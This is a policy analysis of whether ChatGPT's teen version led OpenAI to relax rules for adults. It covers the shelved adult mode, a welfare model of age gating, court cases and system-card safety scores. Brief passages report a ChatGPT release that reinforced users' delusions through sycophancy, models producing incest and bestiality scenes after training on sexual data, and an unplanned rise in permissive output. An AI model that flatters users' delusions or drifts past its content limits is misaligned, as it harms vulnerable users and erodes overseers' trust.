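# Does a restricted version of an AI product loosen the safety rules of the general version?

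## What the question means and what would count as loosening

AI companies increasingly offer the same chatbot with stricter content rules for a protected group, usually teenagers, and looser rules for everyone else. OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people into this version when they give an age in that range or when its software estimates that they are under 18.

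In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a short story in which a character dies by suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in creative writing. If both use the same version under the same rules, OpenAI has to pick one answer for both, and a cautious company may well pick the one that suits the teenager. Giving teenagers a separate version weakens that reason for caution. The question is whether OpenAI then relaxes the rules for adults and, if so, whether it relaxes them further than moving teenagers to their own version can account for.

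### Versions, defaults and the levels of a rule

A *restricted variant* is a version of a product, with stricter content rules, that a company gives to a protected group, such as users under 18. Everyone outside the group receives the *general version*. Some developers also offer a *vetted-access variant*, which is more permissive than the general version and open only to users or organisations the developer has approved.

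A *default* is what the product does when neither the user nor a business customer has changed a setting. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the word in much the same way. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, mainly contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which are "overridable starting points", the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI lists its under-18 safeguards with the hard rules, so a teenager cannot remove them by asking.

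This means a general version can loosen its rules without changing its defaults. Altman's other example was flirtation. ChatGPT does little of it by default, but an adult who asks for it should get it. Letting adults unlock more loosens the rules, but less than changing the default would, because a new default also affects people who didn't ask for it.

A *safety norm*, meaning a limit on what a product does, exists at three levels. One is the written rule. Another is the behaviour that training has produced in the model, which can differ a good deal from the rule. The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI later gave several reasons. The company usually writes the Spec for a point up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the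 Spec, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in new situations.

The last level is the filters, meaning everything around the model, such as monitoring, account enforcement and the age-prediction software that decides which protections to apply. The Spec does not cover them. A company could therefore relax a written rule but leave a filter in place, and adults would notice no change. It could also retune a filter without changing any public text. Anyone who reports a loosening has to say at which level it happened.

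An announcement belongs to none of these levels. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. But according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article from September, the plan had no launch date and the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotic content.

### Four ways the two versions could be connected

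In this report, *compensating loosening* means any relaxation of the general version's safety rules that would not have happened without the restricted version. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise, and at least four explanations are consistent with a company tightening one version and loosening the other.

The restricted version may itself cause the general version's rules to loosen. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the safeguards for teenagers and adds that they also enable the company to "treat adults like adults", which, read literally, is a causal claim. When teenagers leave the general version, a rule that made sense for a mixed audience may make less sense for the adults who remain.

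Or the company may have intended to relax the rules anyway and only cite the variant as its reason. Altman's letter gives this some support, since it says that OpenAI had been increasing user freedoms over time "as our models get more steerable". That reason has nothing to do with teenagers and would have applied had OpenAI never built a teen version. But whether the variant caused the change depends on whether the rule would have stood without it, not on whether the company's stated reason is sincere. Suppose executives have wanted a relaxation for years but can get it past their lawyers or legislators only once they can point to a teen version. Their stated reason is a pretext, but the teen version is still a cause of the change.

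A common cause could also produce both changes. Suppose adults complain that a chatbot refuses too much, a rival product refuses less, and families sue over harm to teenagers. An obvious response to all three pressures is to split the product into a strict version and a looser one. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. The two versions would then appear at about the same time, perhaps in the same press release, without either causing the other. Close timing is therefore weak evidence of causation. Altman's letter set out adult freedom and teen protection side by side, which is equally to be expected whether the restricted version caused the relaxation or both were responses to the same pressures.

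Finally, the variant may make the general version stricter. Elgan (2026) argued this in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, published the day ChatGPT for Teens came out. He wrote that OpenAI had shown it could switch off features that foster emotional attachment and overuse, and that the only available conclusion was that it left them on for adults for profit. That is too quick, since some adults value the freer version and would lose something under the teen rules. Elgan also conceded that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide and that the teen version is only marginally stricter there. Still, once a safer version exists, a company can no longer claim that it is impossible to build, and critics, courts and regulators can ask who else should have it.

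OpenAI puts accounts of doubtful age in the teen version of ChatGPT, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up there. Those adults no longer get the general version, though its rules have not changed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that a new prediction may move even an established user from the adult version to the teen version until they verify their age.

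These explanations can be true at the same time for different kinds of content. A company might loosen its rules on sexual content because teenagers have left and tighten its rules on self-harm because of a lawsuit.

### How much loosening can a restricted variant justify?

Even when the restricted version loosens the safety rules, some of that loosening may be reasonable. A simple model helps separate that part from the rest.

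Let *s* be the permissiveness of a version, with 0 as the strictest setting. Each adult gains b·s from it and suffers a·s²/2. Each minor suffers h·s²/2 and gains nothing. Minors are a share *m* of users. The squared terms mean that harm starts small and grows faster than the benefit, so that some permissiveness is good for adults and a great deal is bad for them. Average welfare across all users is

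W = (1−m)(b·s − a·s²/2) − m·h·s²/2

If the company has to choose a single default for everyone, the best choice is the point where a little more permissiveness adds as much benefit as harm. Setting the derivative of W to zero gives (1−m)b = s((1−m)a + m·h), and so

s = (1−m)b / ((1−m)a + m·h)

Suppose, for illustration, that m = 0.1, b = 1, a = 2 and h = 20. The value of *m* is plausible for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives about 100 million weekly users under 18, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives a total of more than 800 million from a few months earlier. The other values are invented, and using them means assuming that the same content does ten times as much harm to a minor as to an adult.

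With these values, the best shared default is 0.9/(1.8 + 2), or 0.24. If the company then builds a restricted variant and an age gate that never errs, the term m·h drops out, and the best default for the remaining adults is b/a, or 0.50.

Any real gate wrongly lets through some share *e* of minors, so m·h shrinks to e·m·h rather than to zero. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* and The Decoder both relay a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the best adult default is 0.9/(1.8 + 0.24), or 0.44.

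| Share of minors the gate classes as adults | Best default for the general version |
|---|---|
| 100% (no working gate) | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

The rise from 0.24 to 0.44 is the *separation effect*, the part of compensating loosening due to the departure of protected users. Anything above 0.44 is *excess loosening*. A company that treated its gate as perfect and went to 0.50 would have an excess of 0.06. One that went to 0.60 would exceed what even an all-adult audience could justify.

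In the worked example, the minors who slip through the gate each suffer about three and a half times as much harm as under the shared default, because the general version they are using has become more permissive. Total harm to minors still falls by more than half, since 88% of them have moved to the strict version, which the model treats as harmless. The formula simply adds up harms, so by that measure the exchange is acceptable. Someone who thinks a company may not make any teenager worse off for the convenience of adults will reject it, and will want the general version to stay at 0.24 until the gate improves a great deal.

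The top row of the table matters most in practice. If the age gate does not yet work, the audience of the general version has not changed and no rise is warranted, however good the restricted variant is. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, follows similar logic in its code for online services that children are likely to use. Under the standard in the ICO's *Age appropriate application*, a service must either establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk or apply the code's protections to all users. The code governs personal data, not what a chatbot may write, and the ICO adds that protecting everyone by default need not mean that services "infantilise" adults. But the code also requires a reliable way to tell who is a child before a service treats children and adults differently.

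Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the company began at the best shared default. If OpenAI had started at 0.35, separation would justify a rise of only 0.09, and if it had started at 0.44, no rise. The size of an observed change therefore doesn't measure the effect of separation alone, because the old rule may have been too loose or too strict to begin with.

It also ignores adults whom the gate wrongly classes as minors. Including them barely changes the answer (if 10% of adults are put in the teen version, the best default for the rest is still 0.44), but those adults don't benefit from the relaxation until they prove their age. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users do this by sending a selfie to an outside identity service. If a company treats more doubtful accounts as teenage ones, it can miss fewer minors, but more adults will have to prove their age.

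The most serious simplification is using a single number for every kind of content. Sexual fiction, gore and advice on extreme dieting surely have different values of *a* and *h*. If some kind of content harms adults as badly as minors, so that both values are 20, the best shared default is 0.045, and perfectly separating teenagers from adults raises it only to 0.05. Moving teenagers to a separate version justifies relaxing very few limits other than those that existed to protect them.

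### What adults may claim, and which adults

The moral case for separate versions is older than the internet. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state law that made it a crime to sell anyone, of any age, a book "tending to the corruption of the morals of youth". A trial court had fined Butler $100 for selling one to an adult police officer in Detroit. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the law went too far in protecting children because it left the adults of Michigan "reading only what is fit for children".

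Michigan's own lawyer told the Court that the state already had a separate statute against giving such material to minors. Frankfurter took this as a point against the wider ban, which was "not reasonably restricted" to the evil it was meant to address. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that has a working teen version loses its best child-protection reason for holding adults to teen rules. If it then relaxes those rules for adults, it is correcting an overreach, and the change should not count as a decline in safety.

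*Butler* restricts governments and gives nobody a right to a permissive chatbot. It covers only content that is unfit for children but fit for adults. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's current position, set out in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), states may ban material that is obscene for the public at large and may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors. They may not keep adults from material that is obscene only for minors, but they may make adults prove their age to see it. The Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages when more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors, reasoning that the law burdens adults only incidentally.

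American law and the simple model differ on what to do when a gate does not work. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), as the Supreme Court recounted in 2025, the justices struck down a federal law against indecent material online partly because websites often had no effective way to shut out minors without also shutting out adults. Adults therefore kept their access, whereas the ICO's rule resolves the same doubt in favour of children. The two can coexist because *Reno* limits what a state may forbid, while the ICO's rule concerns what a company owes its users. But they show that a gate's unreliability does not by itself settle whether to protect children or preserve adults' access. The simple model favours protecting children because *h* is so much larger than *a*.

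The main reply to *Butler* is that adults can be vulnerable too. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, according to the Australian Psychological Society's summary, that about 0.07% of weekly users (some 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Worries about adult mode also went beyond children. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's own advisers feared AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence.

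In the model, such figures raise *a*, the average harm to adults, and how far they should lower the adult default depends almost entirely on the severity of the harm. If 0.15% of adults suffer ten times the ordinary adult harm, the best default under perfect separation falls from 0.50 to 0.49. If they suffer five hundred times as much, which is not absurd when the harm is death, it falls to 0.29, erasing more than three quarters of the increase that separation had allowed. The weekly share is also a poor guide to how many people are at risk. Different people are in crisis in different weeks, so the share over a year must be higher, but a worrying conversation does not show that a more permissive answer would have hurt the person.

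A defender of *Butler* can reasonably answer that limiting all adults to what is safe for the most fragile of them makes the same mistake as limiting adults to what is fit for children. But Michigan had a separate law for children, and there is no separate chatbot for adults in crisis. Age prediction will not identify these adults, and many of them are in crisis only for a time.

A company can instead respond to the conversation without changing the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain the default model to recognise distress and steer people towards help. OpenAI reported that responses short of its standard fell by 65–80%. The signs can be rare, and Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear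 in 0.01% of messages. But the approach allows a general version to become stricter about self-harm while becoming freer about sex or violence in fiction. A single score for "permissiveness" would average the two changes and hide them.

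## OpenAI's plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI linked freedom for adults to protection for teenagers most openly when dealing with sexual content. In October 2025, the company announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. It postponed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, but released the version for teenagers that August.

### What the old ban was for

How much a teen version can justify loosening a rule for adults depends on why the rule existed. OpenAI's ban on erotica dates from 2021. Steven Adler, who led the company's product safety team at the time, explained its origin in a New York Times essay, which DT Next ran in India as *Moral hazard*. A customer had built a text-based role-playing game on OpenAI's models, and its stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, some of them about children or violent abductions. Both players and the AI initiated these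 fantasies. In one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd".

After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler wrote that "erotica itself wasn't the problem"; his team worried about how strongly users became attached to chatbots, and about how volatile sexual exchanges could affect people already struggling with their mental health.

If that is right, the ban mainly protected vulnerable users of any age, and most of the reason for it still applies when teenagers are excluded. In the simple model, erotica would have a high *a* as well as a high *h*, and separation would justify only a small rise. Adler was writing four years later and arguing against lifting the ban, so he had some motive to stress the reasons that still applied. But he also wrote that OpenAI in 2021 "lacked tools to manage erotic usage safely", so better tools might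 make the ban unnecessary.

By May 2024 OpenAI was reconsidering, and the first draft of its Model Spec mentioned exploring whether it could offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that OpenAI wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they did not break the law or violate other people's rights. In February 2025 the company relaxed its written rules on sexual and violent content (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). OpenAI had no separate teen version at either date, so its wish to permit more came first, although the 2024 wording suggests that it already expected to need some way of keeping children out.

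### What Altman promised in September and October 2025

In his letter of 16 September 2025, Altman set out three principles (privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers) and admitted that some of them conflict. People at OpenAI described the freedom principle as "treat our adult users like adults", and Altman explained it as "extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm". He brought up age separation only under the protection of teenagers, writing that "we have to separate users who are under 18" from the rest.

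In September, Altman presented separation as a way to protect teenagers. He told adults about its drawbacks rather than its benefits, saying that some of them might have to show ID, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults". He did not mention erotica. According to Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI's Foray Into Smut*, he had boasted on a podcast the month before that OpenAI hadn't "put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet", even though doing so would raise engagement.

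On 14 October he announced a change of course in a post on X that Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He then promised to relax the restrictions in two ways and gave a different reason for each.

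The first would come within weeks. OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". People who wanted a chatbot that acted like a friend would get one, with a personality closer to GPT-4o's. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 earlier that year, and some users complained of losing friendships and romances. Nolan reports that one petition to keep GPT-4o drew almost six thousand signatures.

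The second relaxation was to allow erotica. Altman said this would happen in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully", and only for "verified adults", according to Sherwood News.

Only the second relaxation depends on a restricted variant. Moving teenagers to a separate version doesn't make a friendlier chatbot safer for an adult prone to delusions, so the first relaxation has to be justified by the mental-health work. Altman didn't say what the new tools were, however, and if he was counting the parental controls OpenAI had released in September, the first relaxation also depended on teen protections, though surely not much.

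OpenAI published its evidence for the mental-health work later that month, after Altman had announced the result. In the company's tests, according to The Decoder, the share of answers that met its standard rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. These large gains did not require a teen version, and they support the claim that ChatGPT had become better at handling distress. They are weaker evidence about erotica, because OpenAI tested a model that it had trained to avoid sexual content, and a sexual relationship with a chatbot might make emotional dependence worse.

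The post caused an uproar, and Altman posted a follow-up on 15 October. Erotica had been "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults", he wrote, and OpenAI would "prioritize safety over privacy and freedom for teenagers". He also wrote that "we are not loosening any policies related to mental health". This seems to conflict with his statement the day before that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had imposed for mental-health reasons. The two statements would be consistent if OpenAI was keeping its written rules (the "policies") for people in crisis, whom he promised to treat very differently, and relaxing the caution towards everyone that the model had learned in training (the "restrictions").

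Altman also left unclear which version of ChatGPT would change. If "verified" meant that every adult had to prove their age first, adult mode would have been a third version, much like a vetted-access variant, and the general version would have stayed the same. But OpenAI told Nolan that it would put people in the under-18 experience if it could not confidently confirm their age, and let the adults among them prove their age. That suggests that people the software confidently judged to be adults would not have to provide proof. In December TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* likewise described a feature that would infer users' ages before granting access. Under that plan OpenAI would have relaxed the general version, though probably not its default behavior, since adults would have got erotica only if they asked for it.

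### Delay, objections and shelving

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, moved the launch of erotica in ChatGPT from December to early 2026, and TechRadar reported that it might be delayed further depending on the age-prediction system. OpenAI began the general rollout of that system on 20 January 2026 and wrote in the announcement that its safeguards for teenagers also enable it to "treat adults like adults".

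The company did not mention erotica or any other new permission there. The sentence can be read as preparation for adult mode, and a news report carried by LexisNexis mentioned the planned launch alongside the rollout. But it also has a more modest reading, in which the teen safeguards let OpenAI keep the general version as it was. OpenAI listed what it would show teenagers less of, including gore, depictions of self-harm and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Without a separate version for teenagers, there would have been more pressure to restrict these for everyone. A restricted version of that kind leaves adults with looser rules than they would otherwise have had, even though a comparison of the rules before and after would show no change.

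That same month OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on the plan. The company had announced the council's eight members on the same day as Altman's erotica post, which he had not warned his staff about. The members unanimously opposed adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would inevitably find a way in. One member, pointing to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

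OpenAI's employees raised further worries about compulsive use, a drift towards increasingly extreme content, and ChatGPT replacing real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also objected, and OpenAI dismissed her soon afterwards. TechRadar reported that the company denied any connection and that she called its stated reason false. It is unclear from the public record which account is right.

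By then OpenAI had narrowed the plan so that ChatGPT would write erotica but not produce explicit images, audio or video, and a spokesperson called the result smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The age check was still weak, and at its reported error rate up to 12 million minors a week could have passed as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

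In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said that other work mattered more to more users, but added, "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults".

On 26 March the company confirmed a Financial Times report that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research into sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. The Financial Times had also learned of several less public obstacles:

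- Engineers struggled to get erotica out of models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, as The Next Web recounts, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that proved hard to filter out.
- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside".
- Some staff doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and one senior employee left over it. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family", that person told the newspaper, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

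OpenAI was also dropping what it called "side quests", and closed its video app Sora the same week. People inside the company had discussed scrapping adult mode for good, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

The teen version met much less difficulty and reached users in August. Constantin (2026) noted in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot would not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it had feelings. By early December, OpenAI had not announced a revival of adult mode.

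### The argument over adult mode

Altman begins his defence by pointing out that if OpenAI makes a chatbot cautious with everyone because some users are fragile, the chatbot will refuse or lecture many people who are well. Only a small share of users show signs of crisis in any week, and OpenAI had evidence that its models were getting better at responding to those users.

For the rest, Altman argued that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and he compared the plan to the way society sets boundaries with R-rated films. OpenAI would still refuse to help users harm others. Adults who didn't want erotica would never see any, and users whose age was in doubt would get the teen rules.

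There was clear demand for an adult mode. Nolan cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users that found companionship and therapy to be the most common use, and notes that Elon Musk's company xAI already offered a highly sexualised character called Ani. A defender of adult mode could add that people who want adult chatbots will find them anyway, often from smaller companies that spend less on safety. That argument has some force, but no one has shown that users would leave those services for ChatGPT rather than use both, or that ChatGPT would attract few people who had never tried an adult chatbot.

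Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban did not mind adults reading erotica, but he predicted that the plan would "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the age filter. Fortune (2025) reported that his deeper worry was children forming emotional relationships with AI without their parents' knowledge. A far better age filter would address much of this objection.

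Adler's objection is harder to answer because it concerns adults. In DT Next, he complains that Altman offered little evidence that the mental-health risks were gone. He recalls that in spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although the test costs less than $10 in computing power. When OpenAI published figures on how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, it gave no earlier figures for comparison. Adler asks for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, so outsiders could see whether matters were improving.

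The dispute is largely about whether the harm comes from the content or from the user's relationship with the chatbot. If it comes from the content, the comparison with R-rated films works, because age is a reasonable basis for deciding who may see what. But unlike a film, a chatbot can reply to users, remember earlier conversations and tell them it loves them. If the danger is attachment, as Adler and the council believed, age is a poor guide to who is at risk, and excluding every teenager would leave most of the problem in place.

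OpenAI moved some way towards the critics when it shelved the feature. In October Altman had spoken of relaxing restrictions safely, but in March the company said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and attachment. The two statements can be reconciled, since OpenAI may have reduced the dangers of ordinary conversations without knowing what sexual ones would do. However, it had announced a launch date before it had the research it later said it needed. Studying the long-term effects of erotic chats requires that some people have them, which is an argument for a small trial with consenting adults or a study of people who already use rival products, but hardly for a general release.

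### Did the teen version cause anything?

OpenAI used age separation to justify a looser rule for adults. It is harder to tell whether separation would also have caused the loosening, because the feature never came out, but the record of the plan offers some evidence. OpenAI wrote of "age-appropriate contexts" in 2024, named age-gating in October 2025, and two months later made the launch date depend on age prediction. It is hard to believe that the company would have released erotica to an audience it knew included so many minors, so the plan very probably needed a way to separate teenagers from adults.

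Age prediction was running by January and the full teen version by August, but the ban on erotica outlasted both. Even a perfect age gate would have addressed only some of the objections. It would have kept minors out and eased some of the investors' fears for the company's reputation, but it would not have addressed emotional dependence among adults, compulsive use, incest scenes in the output, or competition from more profitable projects. Most of the resistance had little to do with teenagers, as Adler's history of the ban would suggest.

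Some evidence supports the suspicion that teen safety was a pretext. OpenAI had been interested in permitting sexual content well before it planned a teen version, and Altman suggested that erotica would bring growth and revenue, according to the Journal's reporting. But if the age gate had been only a pretext, the company could have launched adult mode in January, when it had a gate. The delay is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the council and the engineers were also giving the company other reasons to wait.

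A common cause explains part of the story better. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was under pressure from two sides. Families were suing and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors, while users were upset about losing GPT-4o and xAI offered companions for sexual role play. OpenAI responded to both pressures by announcing teen protections and adult freedoms together. By the following spring the commercial case for erotica had weakened, partly because xAI's chatbot Grok had caused an international scandal by generating fake sexual images of real people, including children. The lawsuits over teenagers continued. OpenAI dropped adult mode and kept the teen protections, as one would expect if each had been a response to a different pressure. This also means that OpenAI did not build the teen version only so that it could offer adult mode.

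This case shows little sign that the teen version made the general one stricter. The ban on erotica was already in force, and OpenAI shelved its plan to lift the ban five months before Elgan and others could ask why adults should not have the safer product too. The October 2025 retraining did tighten ChatGPT's handling of distress, but OpenAI retrained the default model for the benefit of all users.

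One failed plan is weak evidence about restricted variants, and this one may be unusual. Altman announced it in a post that used the word "erotica", and a senator, the press, and the company's advisers and investors had months to object before anything came out. If OpenAI made a model somewhat more willing to write violent fiction or play a flirtatious character, without naming a feature or setting a launch date, far fewer people would notice.

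## How ChatGPT's default models changed

OpenAI never released adult mode, but ChatGPT's default models still became more willing to write sexual material. OpenAI's tests detected this increase between December 2025 and May 2026, and the company discussed it in technical documents that few users read. An update at the end of May reversed most of it. The written rules for adults barely changed in those months, so nearly all of the change was in the models' trained behaviour.

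### What the written rules allow adults

OpenAI's first Model Spec, a draft from May 2024, told models to avoid anything unsuitable for a professional setting, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unprompted swearing. In the same draft, OpenAI mentioned exploring adult content.

The February 2025 edition still barred models from producing erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, or extreme gore, but it added an exception for scientific, historical, news, creative and other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate. OpenAI said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, though never sexual deepfakes or revenge porn.

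This was the clearest relaxation of the written rule, and it came before OpenAI had a teen version. The new wording also left a lot of room for models to behave differently. A love scene in a novel is creative writing but may also be erotica, so a model can become much more permissive with such scenes without any change to the Spec.

The rules on mental health and emotional dependence became stricter. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes two additions from 27 October 2025. OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even if they think of it as a companion. That section is a hard rule, so an adult can't unlock an exception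 by asking. Thirteen days earlier, Altman had promised adults a chatbot that could act like a friend. Both additions apply to users of every age, and OpenAI did not need a teen version to make them.

OpenAI had announced two further revisions by August 2026. One added principles for users under 18. The other clarified how models should relate to teenagers, handle false premises and describe their own limits. Apart from small edits, OpenAI listed no change to what adults may ask for, so the February 2025 rule on erotica seems to have remained in force after the adult-mode episode.

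### How OpenAI scores a model against its policy

OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on safety tests and safeguards, for each new default model. The cards include a *not_unsafe* score, the share of test responses that do not break OpenAI's content policy. A score of 0.93 on sexual content means that 7% of the model's responses in that test broke the policy.

The 7% figure comes from a deliberately hard test, so it doesn't measure how much of what users see breaks the policy. Models had scored nearly full marks on an older set of tests, so OpenAI built a harder one from real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well. These are typically very long conversations in which an older model has already misbehaved, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The model under test writes the next reply, and another language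 model grades it.

The grader can be wrong. OpenAI investigated a poor score for hateful content in GPT-5.5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons before answering, and found that the score came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

The choice of prompts also biases the comparison. If OpenAI picks conversations because a current model failed on them, that model starts with a low score and almost any successor will look better. An extreme case is the large gain on psychosis and mania after the October 2025 retraining, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Much of that gain is surely real, but the low starting score partly results from how OpenAI chose the test. The same bias makes a fall in the score more informative, because the successor did worse on a test that probably favoured it.

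OpenAI also takes online measurements during A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. These measurements are closer to what people experience. But OpenAI acknowledges that the results have wide error bars, because bad answers in sensitive situations are rare and the trials are small.

Scores from different cards don't form a single series. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 on non-violent illicit behaviour (requests for help with crimes such as fraud) in November 2025, 0.656 in March 2026 and 0.907 in May. OpenAI had withdrawn the model from ChatGPT by May, so changes to the test or the grader must account for most of the movement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest results.

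Comparing two models within one card avoids most of this problem. Each cell in the table below gives the previous default's score, then the new default's, both from the same card.

| New default model | Card | Sexual content | Graphic violence | Self-harm | Non-violent illicit behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | Oct 2025 | 0.785 → 0.910 | – | 0.874 → 0.933 | 0.720 → 0.800 |
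| GPT-5.1 Instant | Nov 2025 | 0.951 → 0.917 | 0.953 → 0.938 | 0.893 → 0.909 | 0.807 → 0.853 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Dec 2025 | 0.917 → 0.927 | 0.938 → 0.946 | 0.925 → 0.938 | 0.853 → 0.827 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Mar 2026 | 0.926 → 0.866 | 0.852 → 0.781 | 0.923 → 0.895 | 0.832 → 0.921 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 0.857 → 0.806 | 0.867 → 0.703 | 0.884 → 0.878 | 0.927 → 0.957 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | Aug 2026 | 0.836 → 0.989 | 0.604 → 0.797 | 0.844 → 0.875 | 0.957 → 0.984 |
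| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Aug 2026 | 0.989 → 0.970 | 0.797 → 0.827 | 0.875 → 0.937 | 0.984 → 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (paid plans) | Aug 2026 | 0.970 → 0.914 | 0.827 → 0.765 | 0.937 → 0.934 | 0.987 → 0.997 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (free and low-cost plans) | Aug 2026 | 0.970 → 0.974 | 0.827 → 0.865 | 0.937 → 0.932 | 0.987 → 0.990 |

The category labels changed over time. The first two self-harm figures cover only conversations in which a user expresses an intention to self-harm. OpenAI called its violence test "violence" in 2025 and "gore" from May 2026. The December figure for illicit behaviour comes from a category labelled "illicit".

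According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paid plans began moving to GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats on 7 October, and the free and low-cost plans began moving to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October. The August scores are therefore for models that ChatGPT no longer uses by default.

The GPT-5.1 row fits the first half of Altman's October promise, a friendlier chatbot within weeks. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, released on 12 November, as more conversational than its predecessor. The score for emotional reliance, which covers replies that foster unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, fell from 0.986 to 0.945, and early online measurements also suggested a slight worsening, with low confidence. Both scores were far better than those of the August 2025 model. If this was a loosening, Altman had justified it by citing progress on mental health, without mentioning teenagers.

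### Fewer refusals in GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 11 December 2025, reported that in internal testing the new model "generally refuses fewer requests for mature content", meaning sexualised text. The tests suggested that the model was no more permissive with other kinds of forbidden sexual content or with content involving minors.

OpenAI wrote that the change made no material difference to "users whom we know to be minors", because existing safeguards for them seemed to be working well. The company was only starting to roll out age prediction, which would extend those safeguards to accounts it believed belonged to minors. For everyone else, it had added filters "intended to mitigate this behavior", and its automated and manual tests suggested that they helped.

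OpenAI reported the change as something it had observed in the finished model, and called the new behaviour an "issue" to mitigate. It didn't describe the change as a goal or mention treating adults like adults. If OpenAI had just deliberately given adults more freedom, it would have had little reason to filter the new behaviour.

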